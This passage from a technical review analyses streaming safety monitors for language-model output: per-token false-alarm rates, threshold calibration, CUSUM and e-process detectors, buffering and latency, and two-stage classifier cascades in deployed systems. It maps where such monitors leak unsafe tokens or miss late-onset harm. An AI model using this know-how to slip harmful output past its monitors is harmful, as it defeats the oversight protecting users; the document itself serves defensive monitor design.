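Let a be the per-token false-positive rate, and T the number of tokens in a safe response. If errors on different tokens are independent, the gate passes all T tokens with probability (1 − a)^T. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

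1 − (1 − a)^T.

With a = 0.1% and T = 500, the gate would interrupt about 39% of safe responses. At the same per-token rate, it would interrupt about 10% of safe 100-token responses and 86% of 2,000-token ones. To interrupt only 1% of safe 500-token responses, it could flag no more than about 0.002% of safe tokens, or one in 50,000.

Without independence, the same per-token rate allows a wide range of outcomes. The average safe response contains T × a flagged tokens, here 0.5. If m is the average number of flagged tokens in the safe responses that contain any, then

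per-response rate = T × a / m.

The per-response rate is lowest, at 0.1%, when the gate flags every token of a few safe responses and none in the others, which makes m 500. It is highest, at 50%, when no response contains more than one flagged token, which makes m 1. If a typical false alarm covers 25 tokens in a row and happens at most once per response, m is 25 and the rate is 2%.

A gate that flags at most 0.002% of safe tokens interrupts at most 1% of safe 500-token responses, regardless of how its errors depend on each other. But if the errors cluster in the same responses, the 0.002% limit is far stricter than needed to stay under 1%, and the gate will miss harm it could have caught.

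Errors usually cluster, because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. A running average or another form of memory makes their scores even more alike, and an alarming prompt can raise the score throughout a harmless answer. But clustering must vary a lot between monitors, since the single-token scores that Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured changed sharply from one token to the next. The true false-alarm rate in the example probably lies between 0.1% and 39%, and an operator has to measure it.

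### Calibrating the highest score

A gate with a fixed threshold interrupts a response exactly when the response's highest score crosses that threshold. An operator can therefore run the gate on complete safe responses, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold above 99% of those maxima. Using each response's maximum accounts for any dependence between tokens. Wei and colleagues kept the audit's threshold when they ran SIREN on every prefix, so their results don't show how many of the extra false alarms recalibration would have prevented.

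*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. Its monitor reads an agent's actions and their results so far, and estimates the risk that the run will fail. It decides once per step instead of once per token, and runs average between 9 and 37 steps depending on the benchmark. The researchers take the highest score from each of n successful runs and set the threshold just above the k-th smallest of these, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

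The chance that a new successful run triggers an alarm is then at most α, because the run's highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 maxima. This holds if the monitor was fixed before calibration and the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

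The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can have a false-alarm rate above the limit. A 1% limit requires at least 99 safe responses for calibration. With exactly 99, the threshold is just above the highest score, and the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2% about one time in seven. With 9,999 responses, the true rate is typically within about 0.1 percentage points of 1%.

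Huang and colleagues set a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, all three trained versions of the monitor exceeded this limit at every setting, with average rates from 10.8% to 13.1%. All three used the same split of successful runs, with 718 for calibration and 718 for testing, so one unlucky split could explain most of the excess. The reported rates also exclude alarms at a run's last step.

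A change in traffic can shift the false-alarm rate more than an unlucky split can. HaloGuard 2.0 applies one alarm rule to all six of its English benchmarks, and Lenin and colleagues report false-positive rates from 0% on HarmBench to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0. A threshold calibrated on one kind of response can therefore produce many more false alarms on another. Similarly, a threshold calibrated on 100-token answers will usually produce too many alarms on 2,000-token answers.

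### Recall and warning time

Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, a monitor may be able to give earlier warnings in exchange for lower recall. Huang and colleagues trained separate monitors to predict failure within the next three steps, within longer horizons, or at any later point. In the table, warning time is the share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm. Missed failures count as zero.

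| Benchmark | Recall, next three steps | Warning time | Recall, any later point | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |
| SkillsBench | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| WebArena | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |

On three benchmarks, the longer horizon gave much earlier warnings but missed more failures. On WebArena, it gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures. A monitor can have high recall and still warn late. A simple detector of unusual action patterns caught every failed run on the other three benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left. Warning time is measured to the end of the task because the labels record only whether the task succeeded, so the agent may have made its decisive mistake long before even an early alarm.

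### Base rates

A false-positive rate of 1% can be far too high when almost all responses are safe. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe, and a gate has 95% recall and a per-response false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million responses, 100 are unsafe, and the gate stops 95 of them. It also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate per response would have to fall to about 0.0095%. To guarantee that rate for 500-token responses, however errors on different tokens are correlated, the monitor could falsely flag only about one in 5 million safe tokens. Calibrating a threshold on each response's highest score at the 0.0095% rate takes more than 10,500 safe responses. Unlabelled traffic would be a convenient source, but it could make the threshold too high because, at these rates,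 it contains about as many unsafe responses as permitted false alarms.

Published precision figures are much higher because test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. On the multilingual benchmark for HaloGuard 2.0, 16.6% of responses are unsafe. The guard flags 6.1% of the safe responses and misses 7.5% of the unsafe ones, with a precision of 75.5%. If only 1 response in 10,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.15%. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than a benchmark, so the real false-positive rate may be lower.

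The assumed share of unsafe responses matters just as much. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) cites estimates that 3% to 10% of the inputs in large deployment logs are toxic or unsafe. If responses were unsafe that often, 75% to 91% of the alarms from the 95%-recall gate would be correct. But models refuse many unsafe requests, so unsafe responses should be rarer than unsafe inputs. An operator needs to estimate how often responses are unsafe in its own product before deciding whether an alarm should end the response or only trigger a second check.

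### Waiting for more than one flag

Engineers often require two flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm, a practice called debouncing. According to Lenin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream does this for every flag. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that both tokens in a given adjacent pair are wrongly flagged is 0.0001%, and the false-positive rate for a 500-token response falls from 39% to about 0.05%.

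Clustering removes most of that benefit, because debouncing works well against isolated spikes but poorly when a topic keeps the score high. Suppose that 0.1% of safe tokens still trigger false alarms, but that a flagged token has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in runs of ten tokens on average, and about 5% of safe responses contain one. The two-flag rule ignores only the runs that end after one token, so the rate falls to about 4.5%.

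The delay from requiring two flags in a row depends on how reliably the gate flags unsafe tokens. If it flags every one, the delay is one token. If it flags each one independently with probability 1/2, it takes 2 unsafe tokens on average to get the first flag and 6 to get two in a row.

HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two neighbouring tokens both score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues object to rules that require a long run of high scores because they can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. For example, "Yes" can be harmful if someone has asked whether to take a dangerous dose. They add that such short harmful answers are rare in most test sets, so a rule that misses all of them can still have a high F1.

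This is a good argument for keeping a single-token rule, but debouncing doesn't protect that part of the rule, so the repeated-decision problem remains at the higher threshold. The company's own multilingual guard departs from the principle because it needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens. Neither rule comes with a guarantee about false alarms.

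### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A run of moderately high scores may be better evidence of harm than one very high score. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a lasting change in a stream of measurements. It updates a total W after each score Z:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k).

The gate raises an alarm when the running total W reaches a threshold h. It subtracts the allowance k at every token, so the total drifts back to zero unless the scores stay high. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, a single score of 3 followed by zeros raises the total to 2.5, and it then falls without an alarm. Three consecutive scores of 1.5 raise the total to 1, 2 and then 3, so the gate stops the response at the third. A rule that flagged any single score above 2 would flag the first sequence and miss the second.

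Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CUSUM on users' prompts rather than responses, to detect adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker optimises and appends to a request to make the model comply. They tracked the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when many tokens seem plausible. They measured each value relative to the median and typical spread of entropy in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. The test set had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts with a similar distribution of perplexity.

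For Llama-2-7B, CUSUM with k = 0 on token entropy had an F1 of 0.818 and an AUROC of 0.878. Flagging a prompt on its highest single-token entropy had an F1 of 0.699 and an AUROC of 0.706. When the researchers replaced entropy with the improbability of each token, accumulation raised F1 from 0.734 to 0.874. Each comparison keeps the same signal and changes only the rule, so these results are useful evidence for accumulating scores.

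The researchers chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on data in which half the prompts were attacks. The paper's figures imply that the Llama-2-7B detector flagged roughly one benign prompt in five, far too many for ordinary traffic. The advantage over the best perplexity method also disappeared at k = 0 when they tested each type of attack with a threshold set on the other types.

A long response would probably need a positive k. If safe scores average zero and k is zero, the total falls only by chance, so its peak tends to rise as the text gets longer. In this study, however, k = 0.5 lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.77 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.80 to 0.70 for Vicuna-13B. Some of the advantage of a smaller k may come from length, because the benign prompts matched the attacks in perplexity but not explicitly in length.

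CUSUM has strong theoretical guarantees when observations are independent and each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of an observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say these guarantees don't apply to their detector, because entropy is only a stand-in for that ratio and successive tokens depend strongly on each other.

### Sequential tests with a stated error rate

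Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, multiplies likelihood ratios until the evidence is strong enough to decide either way. If α is the permitted chance of flagging a safe response and β is the permitted chance of missing an unsafe one, the test raises an alarm when the product reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the response when the product falls to β/(1 − α). For α = 1% and β = 5%, these limits are 95 and about 0.05.

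Suppose a probe flags 5% of safe tokens and 30% of unsafe ones, each independently of the others. Each flag multiplies the product by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each unflagged token multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Starting from 1, three flags in a row bring the product to 216, which triggers an alarm. If these probabilities are right, the error rates are approximately α and β, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tokens on average.

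But the test assumes that a response is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. The first 179 tokens of the pesticide answer are safe. The product would fall below 0.05 after about 15 of them, so the gate would clear the answer and stop checking long before the harm begins.

An e-process removes the need to clear a response. It is a running score that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 on safe text, whatever rule the gate uses to decide when to stop. By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, such a score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 on a safe response. The same limit applies to a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt. If he had more than a 1% chance of reaching £100, he could stop there and expect to finish with more than £1, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit holds for any number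 of tokens, so the gate can check the score after every token.

The product of likelihood ratios in the example is an e-process, since on a safe token its factor averages 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, or 1. But if the unsafe text starts at token 180, the product is by then so small that an alarm would take about 125 unsafe tokens. The gate can avoid this by dividing the initial 1 into 500 equal stakes, one for each possible onset, and changing each stake only from its own token onward. The total is still an e-process, but the stake on token 180 must grow by a factor of 50,000 instead of 100 to trigger an alarm.

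CUSUM on the logarithms of the same ratios has a similar effect, because it discards the evidence from earlier safe text whenever its total returns to zero. With h = ln 50,000, or 10.8, the chance of a false alarm within 500 tokens is again at most 1%. These are the approximate delays in the pesticide answer:

| Rule | Unsafe tokens before the alarm |
|---|---|
| Wald's test | no alarm, because it has already cleared the answer |
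| One e-process from the first token | 125 |
| 500 stakes, one per possible onset | 33 |
| CUSUM | 33 |
| An e-process that starts at the true onset | 14 |

Not knowing where harm begins therefore delays detection by about 19 tokens in this example. Cutting the permitted false-alarm rate by a factor of ten adds only about 7 tokens, so a limit of 0.01% would take around 14 more tokens than a limit of 1%. If tokens really supplied independent evidence, a gate could reach the low false-alarm rates needed when harm is rare with only a modest delay.

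Flags on successive tokens are not independent, which is the main obstacle to these methods. An e-process allows dependence, but its factor must average at most 1 after every possible safe prefix, not just across all safe text. If a safe token has a 60% chance of a flag when the previous one was flagged, the factor after a flag averages 3.9 and the guarantee fails. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) face an easier version of the problem in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* They check whether a company is secretly serving a cheaper model than it advertises, and they can send as many separate queries as they need. Their analysis accumulates evidence across independent queries, not within one long response.

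An operator can still use CUSUM or an e-process as a score and set the threshold from the score's maximum over each complete safe response. The false-alarm guarantee then depends on the responses being exchangeable, which is much easier to check than the probability of a flag after every prefix. Premise 4 is correct that reusing the audit's threshold is unsafe. A new threshold can control false alarms, but it cannot ensure that the gate still catches enough harm in time.

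### Equal AUROC, different usable prefixes

AUROC isn't a good guide to a gate even when it is computed over single tokens instead of finished responses, because it ignores which responses the high-scoring tokens are in. If ten safe tokens score high enough to trigger the gate, they cause one false alarm when they are all in the same response and ten when each is in a different response, but token-level AUROC is the same in both cases.

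Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, prove a related result for step-by-step reasoning. Their example has two correct steps followed by an error. One detector scores the three steps 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and the other scores them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both give the error the highest score, so both have an AUROC of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first detector stops before step 1, while the second keeps both correct steps.

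The proof allows only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.75 would make the detectors equally good, so the example may look artificial. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that restriction. Take four correct steps followed by an error:

| Detector | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

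Any threshold that makes detector A stop before the error makes it stop at step 1, so it keeps nothing. Detector B can keep three steps. Cheung and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on two datasets, where the score with the highest AUROC kept less of the reasoning than another score at the same permitted error rate.

Their method, CROP, keeps every step up to the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration traces whose kept part contains an error, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It then uses the highest threshold for which the result is at most α. If the traces are exchangeable, the kept part of a new trace has at most an α chance of containing an error. The steps within a trace can again depend on each other in any way. At α = 5%, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

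CROP works on finished reasoning, and some of its scores use the total number of steps. Its stopping rule could run as a gate if each score used only the prefix. This gate would limit how often unsafe text gets through, whereas PrefixGuard's threshold limits how often the monitor interrupts a good run.

As with PrefixGuard, the guarantee holds on average, and some groups have higher error rates. The kept part contained an error in 9.7% of traces with ten or more steps, compared with 2.8% of traces with two to five steps. When the researchers trained and calibrated on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, the rate was 14.8%.

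Rare harm is a more serious problem for this kind of guarantee. Only about 14% of the arithmetic and GSM8K traces contain any error, so a 5% limit over all traces allows the gate to miss errors in many of the faulty ones. The kept part included an error in roughly 30% to 38% of the faulty traces, depending on where the first error occurred. If only 1 response in 10,000 were unsafe, a gate that never stopped anything would satisfy the 5% limit. To guarantee useful recall, an operator would have to calibrate on unsafe responses alone, and attackers can break that guarantee by using methods absent from the calibration data.

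## Latency, and how gates and audits are combined

A gate with a well-chosen threshold can still act too late, because the model may keep writing and the user may keep reading while the gate computes a verdict. An operator can reduce this exposure by delaying the text or speeding up the check. Many systems also combine a lightweight check on all traffic with a more accurate one on the few responses that look suspicious.

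### Four placements for a check

Suppose a model writes the 500-token pesticide answer, in which the harm begins at token 180, at 20 milliseconds per token. Without a monitor, the user sees the first token after 0.02 seconds and the last after 10 seconds, leaving out the time to process the prompt. An operator can place a check in four ways:

1. **Hold the whole response.** The system shows nothing until an audit has passed the finished text.
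2. **Block each token.** The model writes a token and waits for the gate's verdict before the system shows it and the model continues.
3. **Check in parallel.** The system shows each token immediately and stops the response when an alarm arrives.
4. **Release checked chunks.** The system collects tokens in a buffer and shows each chunk once it has passed. The model writes the next chunk during the check.

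The table assumes that every check takes 5 milliseconds, that a chunk has ten tokens, and that the monitor first detects the harm in the prefix ending at token 200. The third column is for a safe answer of the same length.

| Placement | First text appears | Safe answer complete | Unsafe tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.02 s | 10 s | 321 |
| Hold the whole response | 10.005 s | 10.005 s | 0 |
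| Block each token | 0.025 s | 12.5 s | 20 |
| Check in parallel | 0.02 s | 10 s | 21 |
| Release checked chunks | 0.205 s | 10.005 s | 11 |

Holding the response until it has been audited is the only placement that doesn't require converting the audit into a per-token gate. The audit runs once, on the whole sequence, with its original threshold, so none of the four premises matters. But every user has to wait 10 seconds for a 500-token answer, or 40 seconds for a 2,000-token one, even though nearly all responses are safe.

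Blocking each token has almost no advantage over checking in parallel in this example. It hides only one more unsafe token, the one that triggers the alarm, and makes a safe answer take 2.5 seconds longer. The other 20 tokens reach the user either way because they come before the alarm. Releasing the output in chunks of one token, each after it has been checked, would hide as much as blocking without slowing the model.

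The result for ten-token chunks depends on where the boundaries fall. If the monitor could not detect the harm until token 201, the chunk ending at token 200 would pass, and the user would see 21 unsafe tokens instead of 11.

Lenin and colleagues recommend that operators who cannot tolerate any leakage on the most severe policies hold back a short buffer of text. The number of unsafe tokens a user sees is then roughly

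D + L − B,

or zero if this is negative. D is the detection delay, L is the number of tokens the model writes while the gate catches up, and B is the size of the buffer. In the example, a buffer of about 20 tokens would hide all the unsafe text. It wouldn't slow the model, but every user would see every token 0.4 seconds later.

### Latency and cost per token

A guard's time per token can mean either how long a response waits for each token's score (latency) or how much GPU time that score takes, and the two can differ greatly. Lenin and colleagues timed HaloGuard 2.0 on one H100 GPU. Scoring one new token takes 22.2 milliseconds for a single response, and scoring one new token in each of 64 responses at once takes 23.7 milliseconds. They divide 23.7 by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds of GPU time per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer uses about 0.19 seconds of GPU time, but each response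 still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for each token's score.

A model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds is faster than this guard. If the guard scores one token of each response per step, it will have scored about 422 tokens when the model finishes, with 78 left to score. In the pesticide answer, the guard would score token 200 after 4.74 seconds, when the user would already have seen about 58 unsafe tokens. If the model waited for the guard at every token, a safe answer would take about 22 seconds instead of 10. Lenin and colleagues note that the guard adds latency only when its step takes longer than the generator's.

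Most of the lag is avoidable. The waiting tokens already exist, so the guard can score several of them in one pass, just as it reads a prompt. Going from one response to 64 made a step only 6.7% longer, so an extra token or two per response would probably add little time. A new token would then wait at most for the current step to finish and its own step to run, about 47 milliseconds in total, while the model wrote two or three more tokens. This is an estimate, because the published timings cover only one token per response in each step.

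The step time hardly changes as the response grows, from 22.6 milliseconds after 128 response tokens to 22.8 after 1,024, because 18 of the guard's 24 layers keep a memory of fixed size. Very long responses are still a problem. Lenin and colleagues trained the guard on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, so they score longer responses in two windows, one anchored at the start and one at the end. The end isn't known during generation, so a gate would have to move the second window along and reread part of the text, or leave the later part to an offline audit.

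### Checking one sentence at a time

SentGuard uses the fourth placement, with sentences as chunks. A buffer collects tokens until punctuation ends the sentence. The guard then judges the whole response up to that point while the model writes the next sentence. Yu and colleagues chose sentences because single tokens often carry too little meaning for a stable verdict.

The guard's training data included both complete and partial responses, with more of the partial ones cut near the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, adding the partial responses raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

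To estimate the added delay, the researchers replayed responses, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 chunks. A check took 36 milliseconds on average.

| Schedule | Added delay at 20 to 160 tokens per second | Added delay at 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the whole response | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Model waits for every check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Checks overlap with writing | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

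Checking one chunk while the model writes the next hides the checking time as long as writing a chunk takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens per second, the model writes a ten-token chunk in 62.5 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, it takes about 31 milliseconds, and checks begin to queue.

These delays apply to the end of the response, but a user may notice the wait for the first sentence more. At 20 milliseconds per token, a ten-token sentence appears after 236 milliseconds and a 40-token sentence after more than 0.8 seconds. The simulation seems to assume that the guard never slows the model down, which would require separate hardware or spare capacity.

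Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. The two sentences are counted from the start of the response, not from the onset of the unsafe content.

Stopping early also saves computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark. This hardly matters in ordinary traffic. If 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each unsafe response averages less than 0.05 tokens across all responses.

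### Reusing the generating model's work

A guard on the same GPU as the generating model competes with it for time and memory. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) measured this for a small model serving one user, as an assistant on a personal computer would. In that setting, the GPU spends most of each step reading the model's weights from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

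Their method, ToRA, uses this idle capacity for a safety check. The GPU reads each shared weight once and uses it in two calculations, one for the next token and one for a safety score. The safety calculation branches off halfway through the model's 28 layers and applies small trained corrections to the weights from there on. It reuses the attention data the model has stored for earlier tokens, so it needs almost no extra memory.

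The table compares ToRA with a probe and a separate guard, all monitoring Qwen3-0.6B. The times are for about 2,000 tokens of context and the memory figures for about 8,000.

| Monitor | Time per token | Increase | Extra memory | Unsafe responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.97 ms | – | – | – |
| SingProbe (probe) | 3.02 ms | 1.6% | 6 MiB | 71.8% |
| ToRA | 3.08 ms | 3.5% | 9 MiB | 83.6% |
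| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B (separate guard) | 5.53 ms | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB | 84.7% |

Over 500 tokens, the separate guard adds about 1.3 seconds, ToRA 0.05 seconds and the probe 0.02 seconds.

The detection rates are less comparable than the times. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe responses in their validation data, but on safe responses from BeaverTails, SingProbe flagged 4.8%, ToRA 8.3% and the guard 8.6%. SingProbe's lower detection rate may therefore be partly due to a threshold that was stricter in practice. The test may also favour ToRA, which learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels and was tested on data from the same developers. On the benchmark published with SingProbe, the probe had the highest AUROC of the three.

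ToRA's median detection delay was 5 tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, a buffer that delays text by about 0.1 seconds would hide all the unsafe text in roughly half of the responses ToRA catches. But the 813 test responses are apparently the ones used in StreamGuard's timing test, where the harm begins in the first sentence 91% of the time. The delay could be longer when harm starts late.

Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained one version with labels only at the end of each prompt and response. At the 5% setting, it caught 19.9% of unsafe responses during streaming. Adding labels at 128 more positions per response raised this to 83.5%, while F1 on finished responses stayed near 81.5.

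The 85.9% increase for the separate guard depends on the guard being as large as the model it monitors. If the model took 20 milliseconds per token, the same guard would add about 13%. ToRA's advantage may also shrink on a busy server, where the GPU processes many responses together and has less idle capacity.

These timings also suggest that HaloGuard's lag is mainly a software problem. Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B is almost as large as HaloGuard but adds only about 2.6 milliseconds per token on an older GPU. Lenin and colleagues attribute most of their 22.2-millisecond step to the overhead of launching GPU operations. They expect the step to become substantially shorter with CUDA graphs, which Zibakhsh and colleagues used to launch many operations together.

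### A cheap check that calls a stronger one

In two-stage checking, a cheap first check runs on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a stronger second check. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per response, and the first sends on a share e of the responses, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the average compute is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything.

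The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute, so reducing its compute saves more than making it more selective. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe that takes almost no compute to run and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The formula then gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the previous compute, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

Two-stage checking also reduces the false-alarm problem. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Stopping a response at every probe alarm would have affected 5.5%, or 110 times as much. Because a first alarm only triggers a second check, an operator can set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all harm.

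However, the second check can't catch anything the first doesn't send on. If the first check sends on 98% of unsafe responses and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 93.1%. The savings also shrink if the first check sends on too much. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their CUSUM score to decide which prompts the guard model Llama Guard should check. On mostly benign traffic, this reduced calls to the guard by 17% to 22%, so e was about 0.8. Most of the guard's computation therefore remains, although the score adds almost none.

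The average delay can be short even when some users wait much longer. Suppose the second check takes half a second, and the model pauses once for it in 5.5% of responses. The average delay is only 27.5 milliseconds, but each affected user waits the full half-second. If the model keeps generating and displaying text during the check, the user can see another 25 tokens before the verdict. TrajGuard pauses the model during its second check, while FreoStream lets it continue.

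### Offline audits behind the gate

An offline audit can run hours after the user has read the response. This is too late to prevent exposure, but the audit can use the whole sequence and a large model without making anyone wait. It can find harm that the gate missed and provide labels for training the next gate.

Finding those misses is difficult when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million responses, the gate let through about 990,000, including five unsafe ones. A random sample of 10,000 of the responses it let through has only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five.

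Auditing every response the gate lets through brings back the base-rate problem, so the operator would need a very strict threshold or another round of checks. Auditing only responses that scored just below the gate's threshold would take less work, but it would miss harmful responses that the gate scored as clearly safe, which may be the most useful ones for retraining.

A gate that disagrees with an audit isn't always wrong. Before creating corrective training data, Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of their guard disagreed with a benchmark's label. They judged that the guard was wrong in 66.6% of cases, the benchmark label was wrong in 19.4%, and 18.1% reflected a difference in policy; some cases had two causes. Training on every disagreement would have taught the guard many of the benchmarks' mistakes.

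An audit is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the gate. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also protected better than combining the two classifiers. The probe had learned from a larger classifier's scores, so training a gate on an audit's verdicts doesn't necessarily give it the same errors.

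### Costs in deployed systems

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their own version of that design with three later systems:

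| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the system in the first row added 23.7% to the model's computation, as the 2025 version did, the one in the last row would add about 0.8%. Two-stage checking explains only part of this reduction. The added computation fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of three.

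The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. The paper emphasises that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so 0.05% isn't the false-positive rate. But if 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one flag in five could be correct.

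OpenAI also checks in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns a high-risk topic, such as biology. A second check, which uses more compute, runs only if it does.

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini. The study tests probes only on the model's input, so in these experiments they work as prompt filters rather than per-token gates.

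The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, but it cost less than 1/10,000 as much. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A combined system uses the probe's result in clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. It had a lower error than either alone, but the error bars are wide.

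Kramár and colleagues also report that a combined system can outperform Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending on 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as checking them all. The two figures may differ because they describe different thresholds, or because the probe sent on mostly short prompts. The test data include prompts with more than 900,000 tokens, which cost far more to check than short ones. The cost formula gives an accurate estimate only if c₂ is the average cost of the cases that the first check sends on, which may differ from the average for all traffic.

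Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive, so they designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They leave the monitoring of responses to future work, but the computation needed to update a probe at every token shouldn't prevent it. Some of their probes use an attention-weighted average, whose weights all change when a new token arrives. They show that this average can still be updated incrementally and exactly by storing only two numbers for each of the probe's attention heads.
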